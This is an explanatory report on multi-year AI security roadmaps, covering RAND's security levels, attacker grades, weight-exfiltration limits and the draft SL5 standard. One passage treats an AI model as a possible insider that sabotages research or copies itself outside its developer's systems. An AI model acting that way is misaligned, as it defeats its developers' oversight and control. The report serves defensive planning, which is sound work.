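# Long-term roadmaps for AI security: their contents, their assumptions and how they hold up as threats change

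## What a long-term AI security roadmap contains

A long-term AI security roadmap is a multi-year plan for protecting advanced AI systems and the organisations that build them from theft and sabotage. More recent plans also cover harm that the AI systems themselves might cause. A roadmap describes the intended protection, the steps towards it, and a rule for revising those steps when circumstances change.

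Planners look so far ahead because the strongest protections are slow to build. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed about thirty security and AI specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose vocabulary several later plans use. RAND concluded that some of the measures it listed might take years to put in place. AI developers, meanwhile, release new models every few months.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

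A developer's most valuable asset is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A thief also avoids the cost of training, and running the model costs little by comparison. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that such a model can process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, for half a cent or less.

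The size of model weights helps the defender. Nobody can memorise several terabytes of numbers, and smuggling them out unnoticed is hard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, contrasts weights with algorithms and ideas, which lack this advantage. Research insights are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

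RAND sorts attackers into five grades, from hobbyists to state intelligence services, with a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). An insider is someone with authorised access, such as an employee, who misuses it or gives way to a bribe or threat. A zero-day is a flaw that a product's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists and even a fully updated system is vulnerable to anyone who has found it. Researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that secures much of the internet's traffic. RAND infers from records like this that a capable attacker probably holds several unreported flaws at any time.

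Isolated networks and confidential computing recur in the more ambitious plans. An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside. Isolation reduces the ways in but doesn't close them all, and RAND's catalogue of 38 attack routes includes digital access to air-gapped networks. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but the data must be decrypted for use, and an attacker with access to the machine could steal it then.

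Planners also need a measure of how capable AI has become. A common one is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

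The figure does not measure how long a model can work alone. METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limits that it also doesn't mean a company can hand over every shorter task, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. In that note, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR now calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A planner who bases an expensive decision on one such estimate is taking a considerable risk.

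### The parts of a roadmap

A full roadmap has eight parts: assets, a threat model, a target state, a capability assumption, steps with their lead times, owners, triggers and a review rule. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) shows the first parts most clearly. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make RAND's highest security level attainable for AI companies.

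The assets that Thiergart and colleagues want to protect include the weights of the most capable models, research, software, the data going into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the outputs coming out (which a rival could use to train an imitation). Their threat model (who may attack, what they want and what they can do) covers operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. Their target state, within reach by 2028 or 2029, is an isolated network with still stricter enclaves inside it for the weights.

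A plan's capability assumption covers what AI will be able to do and by when. This plan assumes that AI companies will be approaching fully automated AI research. For the timing, Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its own successor within one or two years. Both forecasts may be right, but they come from companies with a commercial stake in the matter, and a plan that takes its central assumption from them needs a way to detect when that assumption fails.

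Lead time, the interval between deciding on a measure and having it work, varies greatly. In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) judged that a developer could cut the number of people with access to the weights and set up an insider-threat programme within a year. Security features inside AI chips take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers before a design is final.

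Each step also needs an owner. In 2025, the think tank IFP proposed a national AI security sprint and named an owner for almost every task. For instance, it would assign a feasibility study for a highly secure data centre to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together with the Departments of Defense and Energy.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic maintains on its website has clearer triggers and review rules. A trigger is an event that requires stronger protection. For example, Anthropic would extend its current safeguards to a wider range of uses if its models could significantly help expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

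Anthropic publicly logs each change to its goals and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot carry it out. *Previous goals*, its archive of superseded versions, also contains a narrower review rule that the company would decide on next steps within two weeks of a study of the cost of isolated networks.

A roadmap is easily confused with a standard, which sets out what must be in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the two as separate products. The distinction is sound, but some documents mix them. Thiergart and colleagues call their text a standard, yet they chose its first requirements by lead time and attached a target date, as a roadmap would. RAND says its five levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

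A forecast states what will happen, whether or not anybody acts. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress from the head of an industry body, describes a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's later Mythos model reached 93%.

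That is a respectable forecast, but a company that believed it could still have been undefended. Forecasts of more distant events are much less precise. METR notes that changing a single uncertain parameter in one prominent model shifts the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. Few security teams can wait for that range to narrow, so a roadmap needs a review rule.

Finally, a policy sets out who makes decisions. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. Version 3.2, of April 2026, authorises the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This provision affects who judges whether security measures are good enough, though it adds no such measures itself.

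### Working backward from the date of need

The core of a roadmap is a calculation of the latest date on which building a protection can start. This is the date by which the protection must work, minus the time needed to build and test it.

Suppose a company must have a secure facility working by January 2029, and that building takes 30 months and testing another 6. (These durations are invented for the example.) Thirty-six months before January 2029 is January 2026. Now let the planner, sitting down in January 2026, vary the date of need:

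| Protection needed by | Latest start | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | January 2027 | One year to spare |
| January 2029 | January 2026 | Work must start at once |
| January 2028 | January 2025 | One year too late |

If the need arises a year earlier than planned, the start date has already passed. The company would have to do 36 months of work in 24, accept a year of exposure, or put off creating the dangerous model until the building is ready. A late start causes the same problem. A company that aimed to finish by January 2029 but began only in December 2026 would finish in December 2029, eleven months after the need arose.

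### Four kinds of change that can break a plan

The date of need can shift for several reasons, and some changes spoil a plan without touching its dates at all.

Attackers grow stronger over time, and AI is one reason. RAND scored the feasibility of its attack routes as of 2024 and warned that some scores might change substantially. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents for everything from reconnaissance to data theft, while low-skilled criminals sell ransomware written by AI. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AI models available at the time to find 15 zero-days in open-source software. If a company has left zero-days out of its plan because only states could find them, that reasoning fails once criminals can find them too. Meserole insists, however, that these abilities arrived in line with existing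 trends, so planners could have allowed for them.

The asset can also grow more valuable while attack methods and defences stay the same. Thiergart and colleagues expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and less from selling access to customers. A state would then have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop a rival from having it, and a developer that had planned against criminal gangs would face an intelligence service.

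The AI system itself may also become an attacker. A model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, or that an outsider has tampered with, might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a distinct form of insider threat, and Anthropic plans to monitor its internal records for worrying behaviour by insiders "both human and AI". Background checks and limits on staff access do little about a model that already works inside the network. Isolation does help, because barriers that keep intruders out also keep a model in. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect defences against misbehaving AI to overlap heavily with defences against states, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misbehaving AI.

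Sometimes only the deadline in a roadmap changes. Governments are replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break, and the US federal target is 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports earlier deadlines for sensitive federal systems, at the end of 2030 and the end of 2031. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the work, according to CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption*. But a separate statement, which the White House cyber office co-signed, said the recent advances posed no immediate or widespread threat.

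These changes are correlated. A single more capable model can be more attractive to steal, more useful to attackers and harder to trust with internal access, and its arrival can bring forward the date by which defenses are needed. A planner who gives each change a small probability and multiplies them will underestimate the chance of several happening together.

### Four ways to drive a plan

Something has to make the work start, and existing plans differ most in what that is.

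A roadmap organised by security level takes an organisation through the levels in order. RAND recommends having mature versions of one level's measures before spending heavily on the next. If an organisation must move up several levels within a few years, RAND advises starting the slow parts of the higher levels in parallel. This approach gives a security team a clear order of work but no dates, and RAND states explicitly that the levels do not determine how much security a given model requires.

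Deadlines work better when many organisations must move together, because they give everyone a shared date to plan around. Replacing encryption, for example, involves software libraries, hardware, certificates and a long chain of suppliers, and Help Net Security notes that earlier transitions of this kind took 10 to 20 years. But every deadline relies on a guess about the threat. CNA reports that some experts see a significant chance of a code-breaking quantum computer between 2029 and 2031, well before the general federal target of 2035.

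A capability threshold requires stronger protection once a model reaches a stated level of ability, so nobody pays for heavy security around a harmless model. The drawback is that it can give too little warning. If a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, and the required facility takes 36 months to build and test, the protection arrives three years after the danger. Thresholds therefore suit measures that a company can switch on quickly or has prepared beforehand.

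Optionality means doing the slow work now so that the full system can go live soon after someone decides it is needed. IFP proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models without training them, then full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force initially described activating the highest security level within three to six months of a decision, and its 2026 draft standard gives six months. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough for facilities that only run finished models, provided connectivity and software changes are tightly limited.

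An option still costs money, and its owner may never use it. IFP observes that a company investing heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage against rivals, and that pressure will remain when the company decides whether to use the option. The company must also subtract the lead time from its deadline to find when to start. If the last 6 months in the example above are for activating and testing a finished building, the company can wait until July 2028 to decide whether to activate it, but it must still begin construction in January 2026.

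## RAND's five security levels

By early 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies that tied precautions to what their models could do. RAND (2024) judged that such policies still lacked concrete security plans, so two companies could promise the same protection and mean different things. *Securing AI Model Weights* was RAND's attempt at a common scale. Thiergart and colleagues have since taken the term SL5 from it for their draft standard, and journalists now use the scale to grade AI companies.

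### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people, although its report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. Six came from government national security posts and six from the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats.

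With help from experts and a review of published cases, RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from password guessing to military takeover. The researchers normally included a vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They made exceptions for some newer attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for but could not document in public. Some of the attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

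The experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each of five grades of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation using that vector succeeds against an average technology company with basic protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them takes further steps. RAND's press release gives the example of an attack on a flaw in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of succeeding, and the most capable state more than 80%.

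RAND used these scores as a guide, placing defences against each vector in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1. For example, if a vector scored 1 for the two weakest grades of attacker and 2 for the third, defences against it would first appear at SL3. Eight vectors scored 1 for the first three grades and higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals would have no reason to defend against them. RAND adjusted the resulting lists over several rounds of consultation to allow for backup defences and for measures that depend on one another.

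The procedure is sensible, but the scores are less precise than they look. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. That helps catch mistakes, but nobody can calculate a margin of error from these responses.

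A score also covers only one attempt. The press release's example suggests that a score of 1 includes any chance of success below 20%. If so, an attack rated infeasible could still succeed fairly often. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, and the weakest attackers are presumably also the most numerous.

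### Five grades of attacker

The attacker grades measure what RAND calls operational capacity (OC). They describe an operation, so one state may run many OC4 operations and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. RAND reprinted the definitions in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
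| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
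| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budget rises unevenly between levels: tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Operations costing $20 million and $500 million both fall into OC5 by budget, but a company that had fended off the first could not conclude much about whether it could stop the second.

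Budgets also understate what states can do. A state that has already built its tools and collected unreported software flaws can use them against another target at little extra cost. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the cost of developing a single attack from scratch. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

OC3 covers two very different kinds of attacker, crime syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking skill, but already has access that a crime syndicate would have to work to get. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same. The defenses overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets.

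### Five levels of protection

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" all or most of the attackers each level is meant to stop. Its definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

SL1 is roughly the security a small technology company gets by using a reputable cloud provider and following ordinary good practice. Guards protect the data centre, staff log in with a second factor such as a code from an app, and the system records who has accessed the weights. The security team may be one person.

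At SL2 the company applies the same fundamentals thoroughly. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, gives staff physical security keys, and has outside testers try to break into a system before considering it secure. It also updates software faster. RAND's SL1 allows two weeks for ordinary updates on company devices, SL2 allows seven days for security updates on personal devices, and SL3 allows two days for critical ones. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level.

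At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access. It keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff work with them through interfaces that make copying difficult. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The company also runs an insider-threat programme, sets decoys for intruders and pays an elite outside team to attack it.

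At SL4, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware and uses confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs. RAND also recommends SL4 measures that extend well beyond the security department, including vetting investors, periodically testing employees' integrity and putting leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals.

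Under SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, where nobody works unsupervised. Software and hardware come from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and engineers formally verify key hardware by proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. RAND makes one large exception to the isolation for weights in production use, because a model that answers customers' questions needs some connection to the outside. In 2024 RAND wanted more research on how to provide that connection. It recommended a device modelled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that use a secret key without revealing it.

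RAND's later design for secure inference data centres, which run finished models, addresses this gap. It divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction.

### Slowing the weights on their way out

A limit on outgoing data gives a security team time to detect that a model is being copied. In a hypothetical case where a 2-terabyte model can leave only through a link capped at 1 megabyte a second, a complete copy would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A team that checked the traffic every week would have three chances to notice.

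A thief might not need the complete copy, however. Models can work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and some models consist of many specialised parts, of which a portion might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. RAND also gives an example of a much stricter cap, 400 kilobytes an hour. Applied to the same imaginary model, the two caps give these times:

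| Cap on outgoing data | All 2 terabytes | A tenth (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 571 years | 57 years |

An alarm may come too late to stop a theft that takes 2.3 days, but a theft that would take 57 years isn't worth attempting. A cap on output only works, however, if it covers the total across all accounts, and RAND's own examples are not quite consistent on this. RAND suggests keeping all output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which would be 20 gigabytes here. It also suggests that approved researchers could each have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, thirty times the limit. Someone who controlled all of them could take 200 gigabytes in four months.

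Experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some told RAND that the caps were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group on effectiveness, provided that the weights are large and every way out is capped. It doesn't show how much the caps would hinder researchers, which depends on how much data their work needs to move.

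### What extra layers add

RAND also raises the number of independent security layers, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Attackers at the upper grades may have many zero-days and know techniques years ahead of public knowledge, so the company has to expect some of its defences to fail and needs others to back them up.

Suppose that each layer fails half the time. (This is again an invented figure.) If the failures are independent, an attacker gets through two layers 1 time in 4, four layers 1 time in 16 and eight layers 1 time in 256. Now add a 10% chance that some shared weakness opens every layer at once:

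| Layers | Attacker succeeds, independent failures | Attacker succeeds, with a 10% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 32.5% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 10.4% |

If the layers fail independently, going from four to eight cuts the risk by a factor of sixteen. With the shared weakness, it cuts the risk by only about a third, and adding more layers would never bring the risk below 10%. Once it has eight layers, the company would do better to look for the shared weakness than to add a ninth.

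Shared weaknesses are fairly common. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised one software supplier and through it reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments. In 2022, attackers used a supplier to breach Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and gained a route into 366 companies. If a company's eight layers all trust the same login service, a thief who takes over that service may have to defeat only one layer.

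A layer of security also protects only against attacks that have to pass through it. RAND points out that a second, less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive security, and that heavy spending on defenses against hackers does nothing to prevent bribery or burglary.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Implementing SL4 and SL5 would waste a great deal of money if the first group is right, and even more if the second is.

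I don't expect either extreme to hold, but one piece of evidence counts against the optimists. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges from published cases will tend to underestimate states. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the experts' claim.

The scores show a similar pattern. Opinions were fairly close on ordinary hacking but varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies, and especially on side-channel attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from a machine's emissions, power use or timing. For attacks specific to AI, most experts agreed only that the uncertainty was large.

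Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce this disagreement, because a researcher who can use a model but not copy it poses less risk.

The experts agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which matter most, so a company that can afford only half of SL4 this year gets little help in choosing which half. The exceptions were modern, well-run basic infrastructure and confidential computing, which the experts overwhelmingly agreed were important. In mid-2024, RAND called confidential computing feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use.

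### What the scale takes for granted

RAND made two technical assumptions about the models it wanted to protect. The first is that their weights already take up terabytes and will probably grow. Much of the protection at SL3 and above depends on this size. A dangerous model of only 20 gigabytes would pass through the 1-megabyte-a-second link in under six hours. RAND concedes that limiting the output rate may no longer be viable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

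The second assumption is that customers need constant online access to the model, which limits how far a company can isolate it. This was how the business worked in 2024. If the most valuable models are eventually used inside the company, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, they would be easier to isolate, although researchers would still need to get results out.

Another problem is that RAND assigned measures to levels using its 2024 scores, so the content of the levels would change if the scores did. If AI tools raised a lone professional hacker's score from 1 to 2 on an attack that previously only OC3 groups could manage, RAND's rule would move the defence against it from SL3 to SL2. A company that had met SL2 the year before would no longer meet it, even though it had changed nothing.

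The attacker grades may also become outdated. RAND defines them by headcount and budget, but a small team with capable AI agents might do what once took a hundred specialists. Such a team would have OC3's headcount but OC4's capabilities. RAND tells readers to fit the grades to their own threats, so a careful planner can correct for this, but a plan that only states "SL3 by 2027" doesn't specify which year's attackers the level is measured against.

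RAND also deliberately limited its scope to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out poisoned training data, misuse of a model through its normal public interface, attacks meant to put a system out of action, plans for limiting the harm after a theft, and what governments could do. Its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and RAND expects companies to have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. All five attacker grades describe people, so the scale doesn't cover a model that sabotages its developer's research. The levels also depend on encryption holding, which has been a less safe assumption since the National Security Agency's warning of December 2026.

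### From weights to ideas

RAND filled one of these gaps on 20 July 2026, when it published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights are worth stealing. RAND cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

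A thief can use a stolen model's weights immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains later, given enough chips and engineers to apply it. RAND compares the two but does not claim that methods are always more valuable to steal.

The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including shoulder surfing, risks from former employees, and elicitation, in which a spy draws information out of someone through ordinary conversation. The experts considered several vectors feasible even for amateurs because they exploit the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. One of the newer concerns is that the company's own AI coding assistant, if it has access to the whole codebase, might show an employee material from a project that the employee has no permission to see.

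RAND sets out five insight security levels in addition to its levels for weights. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments with lists of authorised members, and the fourth separates compartments cryptographically. At the fifth, which includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. RAND admits that compartmentalisation is especially awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

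OpenAI had already introduced a similar policy, called "information tenting", in the summer of 2024, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting from July 2025. While the company was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also inside the "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. The policy resembles RAND's second or third insight level, although the account relies on unnamed sources in the company.

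The evidence behind the new levels is thinner than it was in 2024. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, half of them remotely and in their own time, and RAND followed up with interviews and later feedback. The experts voted on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the votes to the five-point scale. The scores therefore mostly reflect how many experts thought an attack was possible, not how likely it is to succeed. The results were also published fourteen months after the workshop, which is a long time given how fast attackers' tools change in AI.

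The experts disagreed along professional lines. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most with an intelligence background considered them essential against states. Those who wanted strong security and those who worried about its effect on productivity were closer than they seemed, since neither group generally denied that strong security was needed or that it would reduce productivity.

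### A control list for SL3

The 2024 report showed companies what an SL3 system should look like, but RAND described assessing whether a real system met a level as a "challenging and even controversial task". RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, comes closer to something an assessor could use. It contains 262 controls against 31 high-feasibility attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls.

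RAND designed the set so that a company can introduce it in steps over six to twelve months. The 2024 report gave no such lead time for SL3 as a whole. A company that started on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027, so no company could have tested RAND's estimate by the end of 2026.

RAND had described two years earlier how staff working from an overly prescriptive framework may attend to the list and neglect their own organisation's particular weaknesses. A list of 262 controls carries that risk. I still think it is worth the risk at SL3, where experts mostly agree on what is needed. At SL4 and SL5, a list of this kind would overstate the experts' certainty.

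### Where the companies stood in December 2026

In May 2024 RAND named seven measures that AI companies should prioritise: centralising copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces, bringing in outside attackers to test the defences, building in redundancy, setting up insider-threat programmes and adopting confidential computing. According to the press release, none was widely in use and all were feasible within a year.

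Thirty months later, the leading companies OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently still at or just below SL3, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. According to the Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah, the grading came from two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it and got no immediate response from either company.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since looked into security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta, 2026). Anthropic itself acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer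 had reached the necessary level.

Anthropic's admission is the strongest evidence of the three, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. It does not establish a level, however, because it is unclear what kind of sophisticated insider the company doubts it can stop. If this includes the disgruntled employee in RAND's definition of OC3, Anthropic would seem to fall short of SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. But it might mean an agent whom a foreign service has trained and placed, who would be harder to stop.

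The report also doesn't prove RAND's 2024 estimate wrong. One of the seven measures, confidential computing, belongs to SL4, and a company could have carried out the other six and still lacked much of what SL3 includes. OpenAI also did a good deal in the meantime. By July 2025, according to Babel, it kept much of its technology on systems cut off from other networks, used fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. Some of these steps resemble SL4 more than SL3, but a company can take them without having completed SL3, because a level counts as reached only when every measure below it is in place.

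The delay may have occurred because the work is harder than RAND thought, or because the companies decided that it was not worth the loss of speed. Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted in 2024, told the Financial Times, in Gupta's account, that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

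A company at SL3 has protection that RAND designed against criminals and insiders. Defence against the top-priority operations of a state such as China requires SL5, two levels higher. RAND's new estimate of six to twelve months covers neither SL4 nor SL5.

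## The plan to withstand top state attackers by 2028 or 2029

RAND defined SL5, its highest security level, by the attackers it should stop, and set no date for reaching it. Two efforts that began in 2025 tried to set a date and work out how to meet it. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, proposed that the US government lead the work and fund much of it. The SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for AI companies, hoping they will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

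### A national sprint

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a programme in five areas: software, hardware, personnel, facilities, and security operations that span the other four. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years.

An AI company's code can run to billions of lines, so Nevo proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove critical parts correct. On hardware, the government would release some of the anti-tampering technology it has been reluctant to share. It would also track AI components from factory to data centre, including along shipping routes, and might stockpile the most critical ones as it does oil. Staff with sensitive access would face deeper background checks. These checks may need exemptions from employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

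The project would begin with a feasibility study, followed by pilot sites and then full data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The study would cover which existing buildings could be converted and what legal powers the project needs. Engineers would use the pilot sites, which would only run finished models, to test the technology and train staff. The government would own the full data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

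Nevo also wants the pilot sites to be available in an emergency to house models that turn out, after training, to need the strongest protection. Capability thresholds give companies little warning, so having a secure building ready would help. A company could move the model there, although it couldn't train a successor in the same building.

The fifth area includes attack exercises every three months. In the IFP essay, Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using real zero-days, break-ins and deception of staff. Some attacks would start from an employee's login details to test defences against insiders. Companies would have to fix critical flaws quickly.

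These exercises would produce better evidence than any checklist, but a clean record would take years to become convincing. If the attacking team could break into a site one time in five, the site would still have a 41% chance of getting through a year's four exercises and a 7% chance of getting through twelve over three years. A real SL5 attacker can also spend years on one target. The agencies would have a reason to hold back their best tools, because they would lose any secret software flaw they used once the company fixed it.

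### Why companies might not do this alone

Nevo gives two reasons to expect companies to spend too little on security. They bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a hidden backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't fall in peacetime. Companies also face competition from rivals that spend less.

The argument about harm is more convincing for sabotage than for theft. Weights are expensive to make, so a company has its own reasons to guard them against theft. Even so, the published commitments of 2025 were modest. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

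Nevo answers that developing the tools creates the option to deploy them later, and he argues that this does not in itself slow AI development, though deployment could. He leaves open whether the government should eventually require deployment, pay for it or leave it to the companies. Only a requirement on all companies would remove the competitive penalty, and it would do so only among American companies.

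### The draft standard

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner started the SL5 Task Force in March 2025. A year later, its technical group had grown to about 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director for their contributions. They add that this doesn't imply endorsement, and no company has committed to the standard by helping with it.

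Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026, with an update in June. It contains 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Ten of the 43 controls mostly direct companies to existing NIST guidance on supply chains. RAND needed 262 controls from the same catalogue for SL3. The SL5 draft is shorter because it covers only items that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Later versions will add the rest, building on the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

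The plan is designed to withstand RAND's top grade of attacker, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and assumes that the company under attack is close to fully automating its AI research. A model that does research inside the company needs no connection to customers, so the draft network has no public-facing parts. In 2024, RAND made an exception for models that answer customers' questions.

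If automation comes later than expected, the exception becomes necessary again. A company that still relied on income from selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or keep a second copy on a less secure system, and attackers would target that copy. The company also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, so commercial pressure could influence that decision.

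The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months for the same goal. Under either target, any measure that takes longer must be in place before the decision. Six months is enough time to reorganise teams and move equipment, but not to design a chip.

### Five streams of work

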